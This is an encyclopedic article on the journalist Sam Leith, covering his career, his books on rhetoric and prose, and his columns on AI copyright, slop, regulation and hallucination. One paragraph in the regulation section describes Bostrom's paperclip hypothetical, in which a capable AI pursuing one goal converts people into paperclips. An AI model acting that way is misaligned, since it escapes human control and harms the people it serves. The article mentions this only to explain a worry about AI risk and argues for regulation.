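# Sam Leith: literary editor, writer on rhetoric, and columnist on AI

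## Career: from Punch and the Telegraph to The Spectator

Sam Leith (born 1 January 1974) is an English journalist and author. He has been literary editor of The Spectator, a broadly conservative London weekly, since 2014. He held the same post at the Daily Telegraph until 2008. A literary editor chooses which books a newspaper or magazine reviews, and who reviews them. Leith has also written two books about language, a novel, a book of verse and a history of children's literature. His weekly column covers politics and culture, and since 2023 he has repeatedly written there about artificial intelligence (AI).

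### First jobs

In 1992, just out of Eton and with a year to fill before university, Leith wrote to newspapers and magazines asking for work. Only Auberon Waugh, who edited the book-review magazine Literary Review, answered, and he had no wages to offer. Leith (2005), in *Sam Leith on Auberon Waugh and Rory Knight-Bruce*, recalled spending eight happy months there reading proofs, helping to commission reviews and running out to Fortnum & Mason for fruit cake. Waugh charmed well-known writers into contributing for very little, though he had to pay the novelist Julian Barnes in claret from his own cellar.

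Leith paid for his food by working one shift a week, for £20, on the Londoner's Diary, the Evening Standard's gossip column. He mostly sold it stories about Literary Review. The Diary's editor, Rory Knight-Bruce, once introduced a grammatical mistake while rewriting one of Leith's pieces. When Leith pointed it out, Knight-Bruce told him to go to Oxford if he wanted to be an academic, and otherwise to shut up.

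Leith studied English literature at Magdalen College, Oxford. He later told Tom Forbes, in *In conversation with Sam Leith*, that he still uses the critical tools he learned there in what he calls "middle brow book reviewing". He said fiction criticism is harder than people think, because a summary and a verdict are not enough. The critic has to work out "what problems a book is trying to solve" and then judge whether it succeeds.

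After graduating, Leith joined Punch, according to his Booker Prizes biography. Punch was a humorous magazine founded in 1841. Its owners closed it in 1992, and Mohamed Al Fayed, the owner of Harrods, relaunched it in September 1996 with the journalist Peter McKay as editor. Glover (1997), in *Media Studies*, his press column for The Spectator, reported that the magazine was losing money and that McKay had given up the editorship after about two months. By March 1997 McKay was writing a new gossip column for the Daily Mail under the pen name Ephraim Hardcastle, with the help of "a young anarchist called Sam Leith".

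Leith comes from a family of journalists and acknowledges that this helped him. He told Forbes that he once confessed to an older journalist that he felt he was only there through nepotism, and the journalist replied that nepotism "only opens the first door". He thinks the problem has since got worse. Earlier generations could start on local papers and work their way to London, but those papers are now in poor shape, and London house prices keep out most people without family money.

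### The Telegraph and the literary editor's job

Leith moved from the Mail to the Daily Telegraph around 1999 and was its literary editor by the summer of 2005. Being a newspaper's literary editor is like running a small department that has a fixed number of pages to fill each week and receives far more books than it can use. Unlike an editor at a publishing house, a newspaper's literary editor does not work on authors' manuscripts.

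*My Week* (Leith, 2008), a diary for the trade paper Press Gazette, describes the job day by day. Leith spent most of Wednesday, press day, correcting proofs, and ended it scrambling to find out the height of the poet Derek Walcott for a Saturday feature. Walcott's New York publisher guessed 6ft 1in, which "becomes official". On Thursday he met the other Saturday section heads, then commissioned pieces, edited the next week's reviews and requested pictures. He spent the evenings at a poetry launch, a bookshop talk and the party for the Orange Prize, an award for fiction by women. He was relieved when Rose Tremain won, because hers was the only shortlisted book he had read and he might otherwise have had to write 600 words about another. By Friday he had 9,100 words of his own to write for five publications, on subjects from Auden's prose to Pixar.

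Mark Amory, who did the same job at The Spectator for almost thirty years, emphasised a different part of it. So many people wanted to write for the magazine, or to have it write about them, that "the largest part of the job was repulsing unwanted reviewers and subjects", he wrote in *Mark Amory's diary* (2014). One poet used to walk into his office and take whatever book he wanted. Amory also found that almost everyone wrote best away from their usual subject; his favourite review was by the politician Roy Jenkins, on croquet. His editors mostly left him alone, though most new ones had a single contributor they could not bear to see in print, and one banned poems. Both men describe a job that gives its holder considerable but quiet power over whose work gets noticed, and that depends on personal taste and acquaintance.

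The Telegraph Media Group made Leith redundant as literary editor on 2 December 2008, and he left the building at once, according to The Bookseller's *Telegraph literary editor made redundant*. The company wanted to cut 50 editorial jobs before Christmas. Leith had also been writing a Saturday column for the comment pages. Stephen Glover, in *I fear a deeper agenda behind the bloodletting at the Telegraph*, called him the paper's "wunderkind" and noted that the other prominent casualty was the obituaries editor, Andrew McKie. Glover accepted that the paper had to save money but suspected a plan to push it downmarket. Press Gazette reported that within days the Telegraph had handed the books pages to Brian MacArthur, who had earlier handled book serialisations for The Times and The Sunday Times.

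### Columns, prizes and The Spectator

Leith freelanced for the next six years. The author's note still on Atlantic Books' *Sam Leith* page describes him as "expecting a child, and out of a job", and says his first book "did terribly". But work came quickly. In 2009 he began a column in the Evening Standard, which grew to a full page every Monday, and he wrote regularly for the Guardian, Prospect and the Wall Street Journal Europe. The Orwell Foundation's *Sam Leith* entry describes him as a columnist for the Financial Times as well. Much of this journalism was about words. Prospect's *Sam Leith* page lists 120 pieces, including essays on swearing, sexist language and "gammon" as a political insult.

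The Standard column brought Leith his main award as a journalist, Columnist of the Year at Editorial Intelligence's 2016 Comment Awards (InPublishing, *The Comment Awards*, 2016). It also earned him nominations at the Society of Editors' Press Awards in 2015 and 2016. The paper still dropped him in November 2018, in what its managing editor described to him as a belt-tightening exercise. Leith told Tobitt (2018), in *Evening Standard columnist Sam Leith axed in 'belt-tightening exercise'*, that the privilege of a weekly column comes with "no security of tenure" and that he had had a good run.

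Leith took up his second literary editorship at The Spectator, where he succeeded Mark Amory. The Booker Prizes date his appointment to September 2014, the month Amory retired. The Bookseller's *Amory retires Spectator* reported that the magazine at first said only that it would "probably" appoint a successor. By early November, Jeremy Clarke's column *Bidding a fond, and drunken, farewell to the awe-inspiring Mark Amory* (2014) listed "our new literary editor" among the guests at Amory's leaving party.

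The magazine's politics are mostly to the right of Leith's. In *It wasn't just Trump who dodged a bullet* (July 2024), he jokingly called himself its "token wishy-washy centre-left liberal". That fairly describes his place among its writers, but he is not a reliable partisan. In May 2026 one of his columns ran under a headline that ranked Keir Starmer below Boris Johnson as prime minister; five weeks later he argued that the hatred of Starmer had gone too far.

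In 2015 he was a judge of the Man Booker Prize, which went to Marlon James for *A Brief History of Seven Killings*. He has also judged the Baillie Gifford Prize for non-fiction and the Forward Prize for poetry. Judging left him with a low opinion of people who pronounce on a longlist the day it comes out. He wrote in The Spectator in 2016 that only the judges have read all of the 150 or so books submitted, so nobody else can say whether a novel was left out because it was bad or because the others were better.

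His work for The Spectator now goes well beyond the books pages. The Spectator Australia's *Sam Leith* page lists 24 pieces by him from 8 June to 23 November 2026, 19 of them published on a Monday. Most comment on the week's news, on subjects such as Nigel Farage, border checks, the Remembrance Sunday parade and a plagiarism row over the novelist Jilly Cooper. He also presents the magazine's Book Club podcast, in which he interviews one author, usually for half an hour or more. The podcast was already running in 2017, and its guests in autumn 2026 included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Marina Litvinenko, widow of the Russian agent whom the Russian state poisoned in London.

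In 2019 Leith admitted to spending his evenings playing *Batman: Arkham Knight* when a literary editor perhaps ought to be reading avant-garde fiction. He began a regular column on video games in January 2024. *Video games aren't a total waste of time* (Leith, 2024) opened the column with a defence of the habit. The text above the article described games as arguably "the least stagnant art form around", since new genres keep appearing, and Leith thought that anyone curious about culture would want at least a cursory understanding of them. His reviews carry a school-style grade, often a B. *Grand Theft Auto VI* delighted him in November 2026, and on a Spectator podcast about it he asked whether the game might be "the last great virtual world built by hand", in the magazine's summary.

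### Other books

Leith has written books on rhetoric (*You Talkin' to Me?*, 2011) and clear prose (*Write to the Point*, 2017), but his other early titles were comic non-fiction. *Dead Pets* (2005) is an anthology of facts about animal deaths. *Sod's Law* (2009), subtitled *Why Life Always Falls Butter Side Down*, is about the tendency of things to go wrong. His first novel, *The Coincidence Engine*, came out in 2011. *Our Times in Rhymes* (2019) is a verse chronicle of the period, illustrated by Edith Pritchett.

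*The Haunted Wood* (2024) is a larger project, a history of children's literature in English and its ancestors, from Aesop to Harry Potter. Forbes, which interviewed Leith about the paperback, called it a "tour de force" and read it as partly an elegy for the lifelong influence that childhood reading can have. The book also traces changing ideas of what a child is. Leith told Forbes that most notions of childhood innocence "serve an adult need", and that people have long worried about modern life corrupting the young. They feared that radio and television would harm reading, and Plato feared that writing would harm thought. But Leith does not dismiss the current alarm over smartphones. He said that television used to be quite boring, whereas phones are engineered to hold attention, and that his own children read less than he did because they are less bored.

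The week the book came out, he wrote in The Spectator about the cost of quoting other people's poems in it. He began from the principle that writers should be paid for their work, and he expected every writer to agree.

### AI as a subject

Leith first wrote about ChatGPT on 12 December 2022, within a fortnight of hearing of it. AI has been a recurring subject of his columns since 2023, but it has never displaced his other subjects. Of the 24 pieces from the second half of 2026, two have AI in the headline.

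ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. During training, the program estimates which word or part of a word comes next in a passage, compares its estimate with what actually follows, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user types a request, the model builds its reply piece by piece, each time picking from the continuations it calculates to be probable. Leith described the result in The Spectator Australia's *ChatGPT* (2022) as "composted probabilistically from a giant corpus of language".

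That corpus is the model's training data, meaning the text, images or other material it learns from. For a language model, this includes books and journalism, and Leith makes his living from both. "I kind of hate AI and everything about it," he told Forbes. As an author, he complained that a technology meant to replace his profession had begun "by stealing my stuff in the first place" and would not exist without it.

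## The books on rhetoric and on clear writing

Rhetoric is the art of persuading with words, and the study of that art. Leith came to like its figures of speech as an undergraduate. In 2008 he watched Barack Obama use them openly and win a presidential election, and he told the podcast Curious Worldview in 2024 that this inspired his book on the subject. *You Talkin' to Me?* came out in Britain in October 2011, during his freelance years, and in the United States in May 2012 as *Words Like Loaded Pistols*. It "didn't sell tons". Leith told Johnson (2012), in *From Mark Antony to Bill Clinton*, that his publisher saved him from the title he had wanted, *On Rhetoric: From Corax to Cartman*, which referred to an ancient Greek teacher of oratory and a character in *South Park*.

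His main claim is that everybody uses rhetoric, mostly without noticing. Asking a waitress for the table by the window counts, and so does telling a child to eat vegetables. Even a speaker who renounces rhetoric is using it. Shakespeare's Mark Antony tells the crowd that he is no orator, as Brutus is, and then proves much the better orator. Salon's *Words Like Loaded Pistols* (2012) singled out a modern case from the book, Sarah Palin's television address after a gunman shot the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in 2011. Palin denied that words could incite violence, and in the same address accused the media of inciting it.

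On the podcast, Leith defined rhetoric as "language plus power" and said this covers almost all language. The classical scheme that takes up most of the book is more useful than such a broad definition because it draws distinctions.

### The classical scheme

Aristotle identified three ways of appealing to an audience. Ethos is the appeal to the speaker's character and standing, logos is the appeal to reason, and pathos is the appeal to emotion of any kind, including amusement and patriotism. Leith illustrates them with a man selling a used car, in a passage that Farnam Street's *Ethos, Logos and Pathos* quotes. Using ethos, the seller tells the buyer to choose his car because of who he is (in the American edition, he is Tom Magliozzi, co-host of a radio show about cars). Using logos, he says that the buyer's car is broken and his is the only one for sale. Using pathos, he says that he needs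 the money to save a dying kitten.

Leith puts ethos first, because an audience that distrusts the speaker will not listen to the rest. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Speak The Speech* (2013), he describes ethos as turning the speaker's "me" and the audience's "you" into "we". His cautionary example is Colonel Tim Collins, who spoke to British troops about Abraham's birthplace and the light of liberation on the eve of the Iraq war in 2003. Reporters loved the speech, but an officer later told Leith that frightened teenage soldiers had no use for that sort of thing. One officer's opinion of what other men felt is weak evidence that the speech failed, but it shows that a speech can have two audiences who want different things.

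Logos is looser than logic, because the argument only has to seem to lead to a single conclusion. A skilled speaker will hurry past any gaps in it. Leith passes on Aristotle's tip that listeners are most easily persuaded when they reach the conclusion just before the speaker does, because they enjoy getting there themselves.

The three branches of oratory differ in their purpose and, roughly, in their tense. Deliberative rhetoric is about the future and urges people to do something because it is right or to their advantage. Judicial rhetoric is about the past and tries to establish what happened and who was to blame. Demonstrative rhetoric praises or condemns in the present, as at a funeral; *Simple Elements of Rhetoric* (America in Class, 2012) calls it ceremonial or epideictic. Leith shows how speakers escape trouble by switching branches. For example, a politician attacked for past mistakes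 starts talking about building a better future, and the opponent turns the argument back to the politician's record.

The five parts of rhetoric are the stages of making a speech:

- Invention is finding what there is to say, for and against, and choosing the arguments most likely to work on this audience.
- Arrangement is putting the material in order.
- Style is choosing the words, in a high, middle or plain manner.
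- Memory is knowing the speech well enough to depart from it and come back.
- Delivery is the use of voice, pace and gesture.

Leith illustrates invention with the owner of a rock venue who wants to raise ticket prices. The owner will promise customers better bands but need a different argument for the shareholders. For arrangement, Leith follows *Ad Herennium*, a Roman handbook that divides a speech into six parts: an introduction, the facts, the points in dispute, the speaker's case, the rebuttal of the other side, and a conclusion. He warns that the statement of facts is one of the best places to slant a case, because the speaker seems neutral there.

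Memory matters even to speakers with notes. *Winning words* (Preston, 2011) recounts the book's example of Martin Luther King, who had used the "I have a dream" passage many times before and decided to include it in his 1963 Washington speech only while he was giving it. Leith gives delivery the most weight. When asked on the podcast, he guessed that delivery accounts for 70 percent of a good speech's success and writing for 30 percent.

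### A worked example: Lincoln at Gettysburg

In an extract from the American edition, Leith (2012) calls Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address "an absolute masterpiece of the plain style", and argues that its plainness hides a great deal of patterning. Lincoln gave the speech on 19 November 1863, at the dedication of a cemetery for Union soldiers. The main speaker, Edward Everett, talked for more than two hours and compared the dead to the Greeks who fell at Marathon, while Lincoln spoke for a couple of minutes and used about 250 words.

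The most famous phrase, "government of the people, by the people, for the people", combines three figures. It is a tricolon, a group of three parallel items, which gives listeners a sense of completeness. It is also an epistrophe, because each item ends with the same words, and the repetition keeps "the people" in listeners' minds. Finally, it is a zeugma, in which one word serves several others. Lincoln says "government" only once for all three items, which keeps the phrase short enough to remember.

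Earlier, Lincoln says that "we cannot dedicate", "we cannot consecrate" and "we cannot hallow" the ground. Starting successive phrases with the same words is called anaphora. It builds suspense here because the audience has come to dedicate a cemetery, and Lincoln tells them three times that they cannot before he explains that the soldiers already have. He then uses antithesis, the pairing of opposites, to set "what we say here" against "what they did here", and the living against the dead. The contrast makes him seem modest, which is an appeal to ethos, and puts his listeners in the soldiers' debt.

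Leith also points to the repeated words that tie the sentences together. The clearest case is "dedicate", which occurs six times in its various forms, with a changing object. First the nation is dedicated to the idea that all men are created equal, then the crowd has come to dedicate a piece of ground, and finally the living must dedicate themselves to finishing the work. By repeating the word, Lincoln moves from a ceremony to a call to carry on the war, or in classical terms, from demonstrative to deliberative rhetoric. Lincoln also says "we" ten times and never "I".

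Leith exaggerates when he writes that the Gettysburg Address has no proper nouns and no descriptive adjectives. Lincoln mentions God, "brave men" and "honored dead". But he leaves out Gettysburg, the Union and every soldier's name, which lets his words apply well beyond the battle.

Leith infers the speech's effects from its wording, so it is harder to know how the people there responded. The only contemporary verdict he quotes is from The Times of London, which told its readers that Lincoln's "luckless sallies" had made the ceremony ludicrous. A well-made speech can also fail. In an extract from a later edition, Leith (2023) admires Lincoln's First Inaugural Address, in which the president tried to avert civil war by sounding like a reasonable man thinking aloud. Lincoln said near the end, "We are not enemies, but friends," but the war began within six weeks.

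### Reviews and later editions

Most reviewers enjoyed the book, mainly for its jokes and examples. Salon called it "delightful and illuminating", and Publishers Weekly (*Words Like Loaded Pistols*, 2012) called it "sassy, smart". Preston found it elegant and very funny, though his review was for The Spectator, to which Leith then contributed. In The Independent, Carty (*You Talkin' To Me?*, 2011) thought Leith especially good on what Obama owed to Lincoln and King. Obama's favourite figure is anaphora, though his best-known line, "Yes we can", uses epistrophe.

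The same liveliness annoyed Ian Birrell, a former political speechwriter. In *Well, that’s easy for you to say, Mr President…* (The Observer, 2011), he complained that the examples go by too quickly and that the mixture of slang and classics sometimes jars. He was referring to Leith's comparison of "Friends, Romans, countrymen" to the opening bars of AC/DC's "Back in Black".

Others objected to the terminology. Leith says that explaining rhetoric to a human being should be like explaining water to a fish, and Kirkus Reviews replied that his heavy use of terms like "hypallage" and "enargia" rather undermines this. Salon expected many readers to forget the terms promptly. Leith answered in his interview with Johnson that people use the devices without knowing their names. Nobody needs the word "erotema" (a rhetorical question) to ask an estate agent whether he wants a punch in the teeth. That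 answers Kirkus's objection, but it also implies that a reader could skip most of the Greek and lose little. The names are most useful to someone analysing a speech, as with Lincoln's.

The more serious complaints were about what Leith left unexplained. Carty wanted to know how Hitler's hysteria won people over, and did not think a description of his slow starts and mounting rage was enough. A story Leith tells suggests why technique cannot be the whole answer. At a party in Munich in 1920, Hitler ranted in much the same way, and the other guests felt trapped with a lunatic. He already had the manner, and it was largely his audience and its circumstances that changed in the following years. The Greeks called this timeliness *kairos*, which Leith himself calls a key concept.

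Courteau (2012), in *Guided by Voices*, picked out two remarks that Leith makes and then drops: that the Western tradition handles either/or questions better than questions with several answers, and that the study of rhetoric declined just as women gained education and the vote. Craig Mattson, who teaches public speaking, wrote in *How to Speak in Public* that Leith treats all modern academics who study language as post-structuralists who distrust words, and so ignores four decades of work by rhetoricians such as Michael Calvin McGee and Barbara Biesecker. He also disliked the label "Champions of Rhetoric" for the chapters on famous speakers, because it separates the speakers from the situations they spoke in. He still thought that Leith covered the figures in more depth than most introductory textbooks, and he admired Leith's ear for humour in serious speeches, such as King's reference to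 "every hill and molehill of Mississippi".

The original subtitle, *Rhetoric from Aristotle to Obama*, dated quickly. In April 2019, Profile Books published an updated British edition, *You Talkin' To Me?*, with the subtitle *Rhetoric from Aristotle to Trump and Beyond*. In the United States, the publisher's description of the 2016 paperback of *Words Like Loaded Pistols* still ended with Obama and named Hitler and Richard Nixon as the villains. The May 2023 edition is subtitled *The Power of Rhetoric from the Iron Age to the Information Age*, and its description replaces Nixon with Donald Trump and adds Volodymyr Zelensky to the speakers. Its Lincoln chapter still opens with the account of his squeaky voice.

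Trump fits the scheme better than one might expect from his broken sentences. On the podcast, Leith described him as a master of pathos who makes audiences feel rage and pity. Trump often leaves a sentence unfinished, as a stand-up comic might, and the crowd completes it. This makes the listeners part of the performance and can leave them, rather than him, to say the most inflammatory words.

### Write to the Point

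*Write to the Point* (Profile Books, 2017) applies the thinking in Leith's book on rhetoric to prose. The rhetoric book uses the old term "decorum" for fitting a speech to its audience's expectations, and the equivalent section in *Write to the Point* is called "Audience-Awareness, Or, Baiting the Hook". According to a summary by a student, Perry Newsome, Leith explained the image in a talk at the London School of Economics in December 2018. He said a writer should "bait the hook with what the fish likes", which means first finding out who the readers are and what kind of language they prefer.

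This gives him an answer to the long quarrel over correct English. Prescriptivists, such as Simon Heffer and Lynne Truss, hold that writers must obey the language's rules. Descriptivists, such as Steven Pinker and Oliver Kamm, reply that many of these rules are only conventions and that usage changes. West (2018), reviewing the book for the Times Literary Supplement, placed Leith between the two camps. Leith agrees with the descriptivists that the ban on split infinitives is nonsense, but he points out that an employer who believes in it may take a split infinitive in a job application as a sign of carelessness. Knowing the audience is therefore "always more important than knowing a set of rules and prohibitions".

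As practical advice this is hard to fault, but writers who follow it will go on obeying rules they think baseless, which helps preserve those rules. Leith asks how a usage will affect a particular reader, while the two camps are arguing about whether it is correct.

On building sentences, his advice is to put the subject, verb and object as near the beginning as possible. Every clause that comes before the subject is something the reader has to hold in mind without yet knowing what it is about. Leith recommends "right-branching" sentences, which begin with the main statement and add the qualifications afterwards. The following example is not from the book, but follows its rule. A council might write:

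> The library on Mill Road will close at five from January, following a council staffing review over the summer and despite objections from residents who use the building in the evenings.

The reader gets through 24 words before reaching the library. The same words in a different order are much easier:

The library on Mill Road will close at five from January, following the council's summer staffing review and despite objections from residents who use it in the evenings.

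Now the first 11 words contain the news, and a reader in a hurry can stop there. But the audience matters more than the rule, so in a letter to the residents who had objected, it might be wiser to begin with their objections.

Leith also cares about how prose sounds, and tells writers to read their work aloud and reconsider the wording wherever they stumble. He tells the story of the restaurant critic Giles Coren, who sent a furious, obscene email to the sub-editors of The Times in 2008 after one of them cut the word "a" from a review. Coren complained that the cut had left the piece ending on an unstressed syllable, which he said he had never done in 350 reviews.

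West called the book a "first class guide" and thought Leith was at his best on rhythm, but found the grammar section somewhat forbidding, especially on the tenses and moods of verbs. He suggested that learning a fairly simple foreign language, such as Italian, might be a better way to pick up grammar. Starck (2018), in *Write to the point*, instead praised the book as free of technicalities. He had tried passages on parentheses and the passive voice on final-year journalism students in Australia, who liked them enough to photograph the pages. West found other topics hardest, so both reviewers may be right. The students' approval shows that they found Leith clear, but it doesn't show that their writing improved.

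The American edition, *Write to the Point* (2018), has a new subtitle, *A Master Class on the Fundamentals of Writing for Any Purpose*. Its publisher advertised it with the slogan that great writers know the rules and "follow their instincts". This summarizes Leith's advice poorly, because he tells writers to follow the reader's instincts.

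## Columns on AI as a public matter: copyright, slop and danger

In mid-2023, Leith came across a fifteen-second AI-generated video of Boris Johnson devouring raw onions, which his children had found on YouTube and were watching on repeat. In *YouTube and the final state of total Kippleization*, he half-seriously called this the moment he knew that civilisation was doomed. The video had taken far less thought than the kind of writing he describes in *Write to the Point*, where he assumes that a writer chooses words with a particular reader in mind.

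### Kipple

The title alludes to Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), set on a largely deserted Earth after a nuclear war. J. R. Isidore, a character who lives alone in an abandoned apartment block, uses the word "kipple" for useless objects, such as junk mail and gum wrappers, that seem to multiply when nobody is around. His first law, "kipple drives out nonkipple", adapts Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Isidore thinks the whole universe is heading for total kippleization. Leith thought the internet had speeded this up.

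Leith admitted that every generation looks down on its children's entertainment, and that his own had watched *The Clangers*. But he argued that until now a human being had "selected and arranged and programmed" even the silliest culture. YouTube's software instead offers viewers more of whatever they have already watched. He thought Amazon and Netflix were shaping the canon of books and films in the same way, in "ever smaller feedback loops".

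This works better as an argument about recommendation software than about generative AI. His children were just as taken that evening with a clip from a real interview in which Johnson enthused about steak and oven chips. A person also had to think of the onion video, type the request and decide the result was worth posting. AI mainly made the video cheap to produce, a point Leith did not develop until 2025.

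### DeepSeek and OpenAI's complaint

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled the best American ones and cost much less to run. *DeepSeek and the not-so-Sputnik moment* (Malik, 2025) described plummeting share prices and much talk of the United States losing its technological supremacy. In *The AI industry has been given a taste of its own medicine*, published on 3 February, Leith laughed at the "cratered stock prices of the AI oligarchs". He laughed harder at OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had trained its model on OpenAI's work without permission, since OpenAI had treated authors in much the same way.

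The complaint concerned distillation, in which a developer asks an existing model a very large number of questions and trains a new one to imitate the answers. Leith described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "whining" that DeepSeek had cheated. The company's spokeswoman was more cautious, and the Australian news site Startup Daily quoted her as saying that OpenAI was "reviewing indications" of improper distillation. The two grievances also differ in law, because authors object to the copying of their books, while OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its output. The complaint is still ironic despite these differences, and other journalists enjoyed the irony too. The technology site 404 Media headlined its report *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us*.

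Leith expected a Chinese market leader to care no more about privacy or intellectual property than DeepSeek's Western competitors, and he feared that those competitors would now push their products even harder to recover their costs. He was already annoyed with Microsoft for adding its Copilot assistant to his Office subscription and charging him for it. When he asked the company to justify this, its public relations firm took nearly a week to reply that it had no official comment. Leith concluded that technology companies were forcing AI on people because it was less useful than they had hoped. This is a guess about their motive, since companies also push products they believe in.

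He called the use of other people's work AI's "original sin". He allowed that developers could train only on out-of-copyright text, but said the models would then sound like "1890s flaneurs or something". Some researchers have since deliberately tried something close to this. In April 2026 the historian Benjamin Breen discussed "vintage" language models such as Talkie-1930, and asked whether they might start a new field in the humanities.

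### The British copyright proposal

The column also attacked the British government, which was then consulting the public about copyright and AI. Copying a protected work in Britain normally requires the owner's permission. Since 2014 the law has made an exception for computer analysis of texts, but only for non-commercial research. The government's preferred plan was to extend the exception to commercial AI. Developers could then train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out, but they would have to disclose more about their training data.

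Ministers argued that the existing law served nobody well. Developers could not be sure what it allowed, and authors struggled to find out whether a company had used their work, let alone get paid for it. A developer could also train a model in a country with looser rules and then sell it in Britain, so a strict law might drive away investment without earning writers anything. The European Union already had a similar exception with an opt-out. Under the British plan, copyright owners who opted out could still sell licences.

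Leith objected first on principle, because the plan meant "letting AI companies take anyone's work for free" unless the owner told them not to, whereas ordinarily anyone who wants to use someone else's property has to ask. He had already said in a January 2024 essay that unlicensed training deserves redress. He also agreed with the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro that nobody believed an opt-out would work. Authors had reason to doubt it, since a novelist can put a notice on her own website but not on every pirated copy of her book, and the notice comes too late for models already trained on the book.

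Leith never answered the government's point about training abroad. Even if Parliament refuses the exception, a company can train on his books in California. He also has a personal interest in the outcome, as do the newspapers and publishers that, The Spectator noted, backed the artists' campaign against unregulated AI. That interest is no reason to reject his argument, but it may help explain why he gave the opposing argument so little space.

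Leith was too gloomy about the politics. He called the consultation a "fig-leaf" for a decision already taken, because Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had announced a 50-point AI plan before it closed. But only 3 percent of those who answered the question about the options chose the government's preferred one, and the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill to try to force AI companies to disclose what they had used. The resulting Act, passed in June 2025, required ministers only to report on the problem. When they reported in March 2026, they dropped their preference for the opt-out and adopted no alternative. Authors therefore kept their existing rights, but still could not easily find out who had used their work.

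### The case for regulation

On 24 February 2025, the day before the consultation closed, Leith argued in *AI needs to be regulated* that the copyright plan was part of a wider pattern. He wrote that governments everywhere were desperate for growth and terrified of being left behind, so they were holding "a Dutch auction of principles and standards". His example was the American vice-president, JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that regulation should "foster" AI rather than "strangle it". Leith, who had written a book on rhetoric, said Vance had placed "a giant thumb on the rhetorical scales", because most people would think it nicer to foster babies than to strangle them.

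Leith saw potential for AI in protein-folding, weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and epidemiology, and said there was "a ton it can do that we should all welcome". But people were already using it for fraud, political manipulation, cheating in education and pornographic fakes of real women. He also worried that it could give a school dropout the equivalent of an advanced degree in chemistry or virology, which would be useful to a terrorist.

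Leith also raised what he called the "control problem", the difficulty of ensuring that a powerful AI does not pursue aims that conflict with humanity's. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip example, in which someone instructs a highly capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but it has no other goal, so it eventually turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Leith thought that a race for private profit made this kind of accident more likely, because companies rushing to be first would take less care.

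He argued that people could hope for the best from AI but should "regulate for the worst", as Britain already does with other dangers. It has strict rules for laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, watches who buys the ingredients of explosives and does not let Tesco sell assault rifles. The government was even trying to limit strong encryption, though it wanted to leave AI companies alone.

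This is a good answer to people who treat every rule as a threat to growth, but it is thin as a policy. Leith says almost nothing about what the rules should require, beyond fair competition and international cooperation. Each of his precedents involves a specific danger and a specific restriction, while the AI harms he lists call for several unrelated restrictions. A law against fake pornography would punish the people who make it, and universities can deal with cheating by changing how they set exams. Neither measure would address the control problem, which would require governments to test or restrict the models themselves.

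### Slop

At the end of March 2025, users of ChatGPT's new image generator began turning photographs, paintings and film scenes into cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The White House posted a cartoon of immigration officers arresting a weeping woman, and the Israeli army posted cartoons of its soldiers. In *AI slop is flooding the zone* (5 April 2025), Leith treated the craze as a warning about slop, which is low-quality AI output published in bulk.

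Leith set aside his objections about copyright and data centres' water use and argued on artistic grounds. He said people love Studio Ghibli for its storytelling and its view of the world, which the drawing style only represents. He compared copying the style alone to putting up McDonald's golden arches over a building that could not produce a hamburger.

His larger point was that generative AI removes the last barrier to publishing a half-baked idea, which is the effort of writing the book. A book on a shop's front table has already had to get past an agent, an editor, a publisher's acquisitions meeting, the shop's buyers and perhaps a literary editor. Leith conceded that these gatekeepers make mistakes; Solvej Balle first published her acclaimed *On the Calculation of Volume* herself. But even self-published authors have had to write their books, and many people who try discover that an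 idea that sounded good in the pub will not hold their own interest for dozens of hours, let alone a reader's.

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel set a Ghibli scene that had taken an artist 15 months beside an imitation he had prompted in 30 seconds. The imitation was imperfect because all the action ran in one direction, without the original's chaos. Anyone comparing the pictures can see that fault without knowing how long either took. This is a problem for Leith's claim that the results "are worth exactly what the effort put into them suggests", as is the fact that many bad novels took years to write.

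Leith is more persuasive on what effort does for the person making something, and on what happens to everybody else when that effort disappears. He recalled that the early internet was supposed to help people find the good things among the rubbish. If anyone can make an image in seconds, the public has far more to sort through. Even so, most of the Ghibli pictures were jokes, and nobody was offering them as rivals to a published book.

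Leith's quotation from Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder, is shaky evidence. Leith wrote that Miyazaki had called generative AI "an insult to life itself". The Intrinsic Perspective traces the remark to a documentary in which Miyazaki was reacting, in 2016, to a computer-animated figure that dragged itself along the ground by its head, years before programs like ChatGPT existed.

The column ended by returning to Philip K. Dick's idea that kipple drives out nonkipple. A shorter American version appeared in May 2025 as *ChatGPT is destroying creativity*. It kept the argument about effort but cut the defence of gatekeepers and the admission that they are "far from infallible".

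### Humphrey

In June 2025 the minister Pat McFadden announced that 400,000 civil servants would learn to use Humphrey, a set of AI tools that shares its name with the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*. In *Does anyone really want AI civil servants?* (15 June 2025), Leith wrote that the fictional Sir Humphrey at least thwarted his minister out of intelligence and concern for the country, whereas an AI would do so for no reason at all.

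He was referring to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A model that picks probable next words can produce a convincing reference to a legal case whether or not the case exists. Lawyers had already submitted invented citations to courts, and American newspapers had printed a summer reading list that included imaginary books. Leith feared similar errors in the tax and benefits systems. The government promised "meaningful human control", but he doubted that a tired official would check a plausible answer near the end of the working day.

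His main comparison was with the Post Office scandal, in which the organisation prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was faulty, but it was conventional software, not a language model. The disaster happened because officials trusted the computer and would not listen to the sub-postmasters. The comparison therefore supports Leith's worry about credulous staff, but it gives no reason to think that a language model is worse than other software. It is a reason for independent checks and a proper right of appeal, whatever program a department uses.

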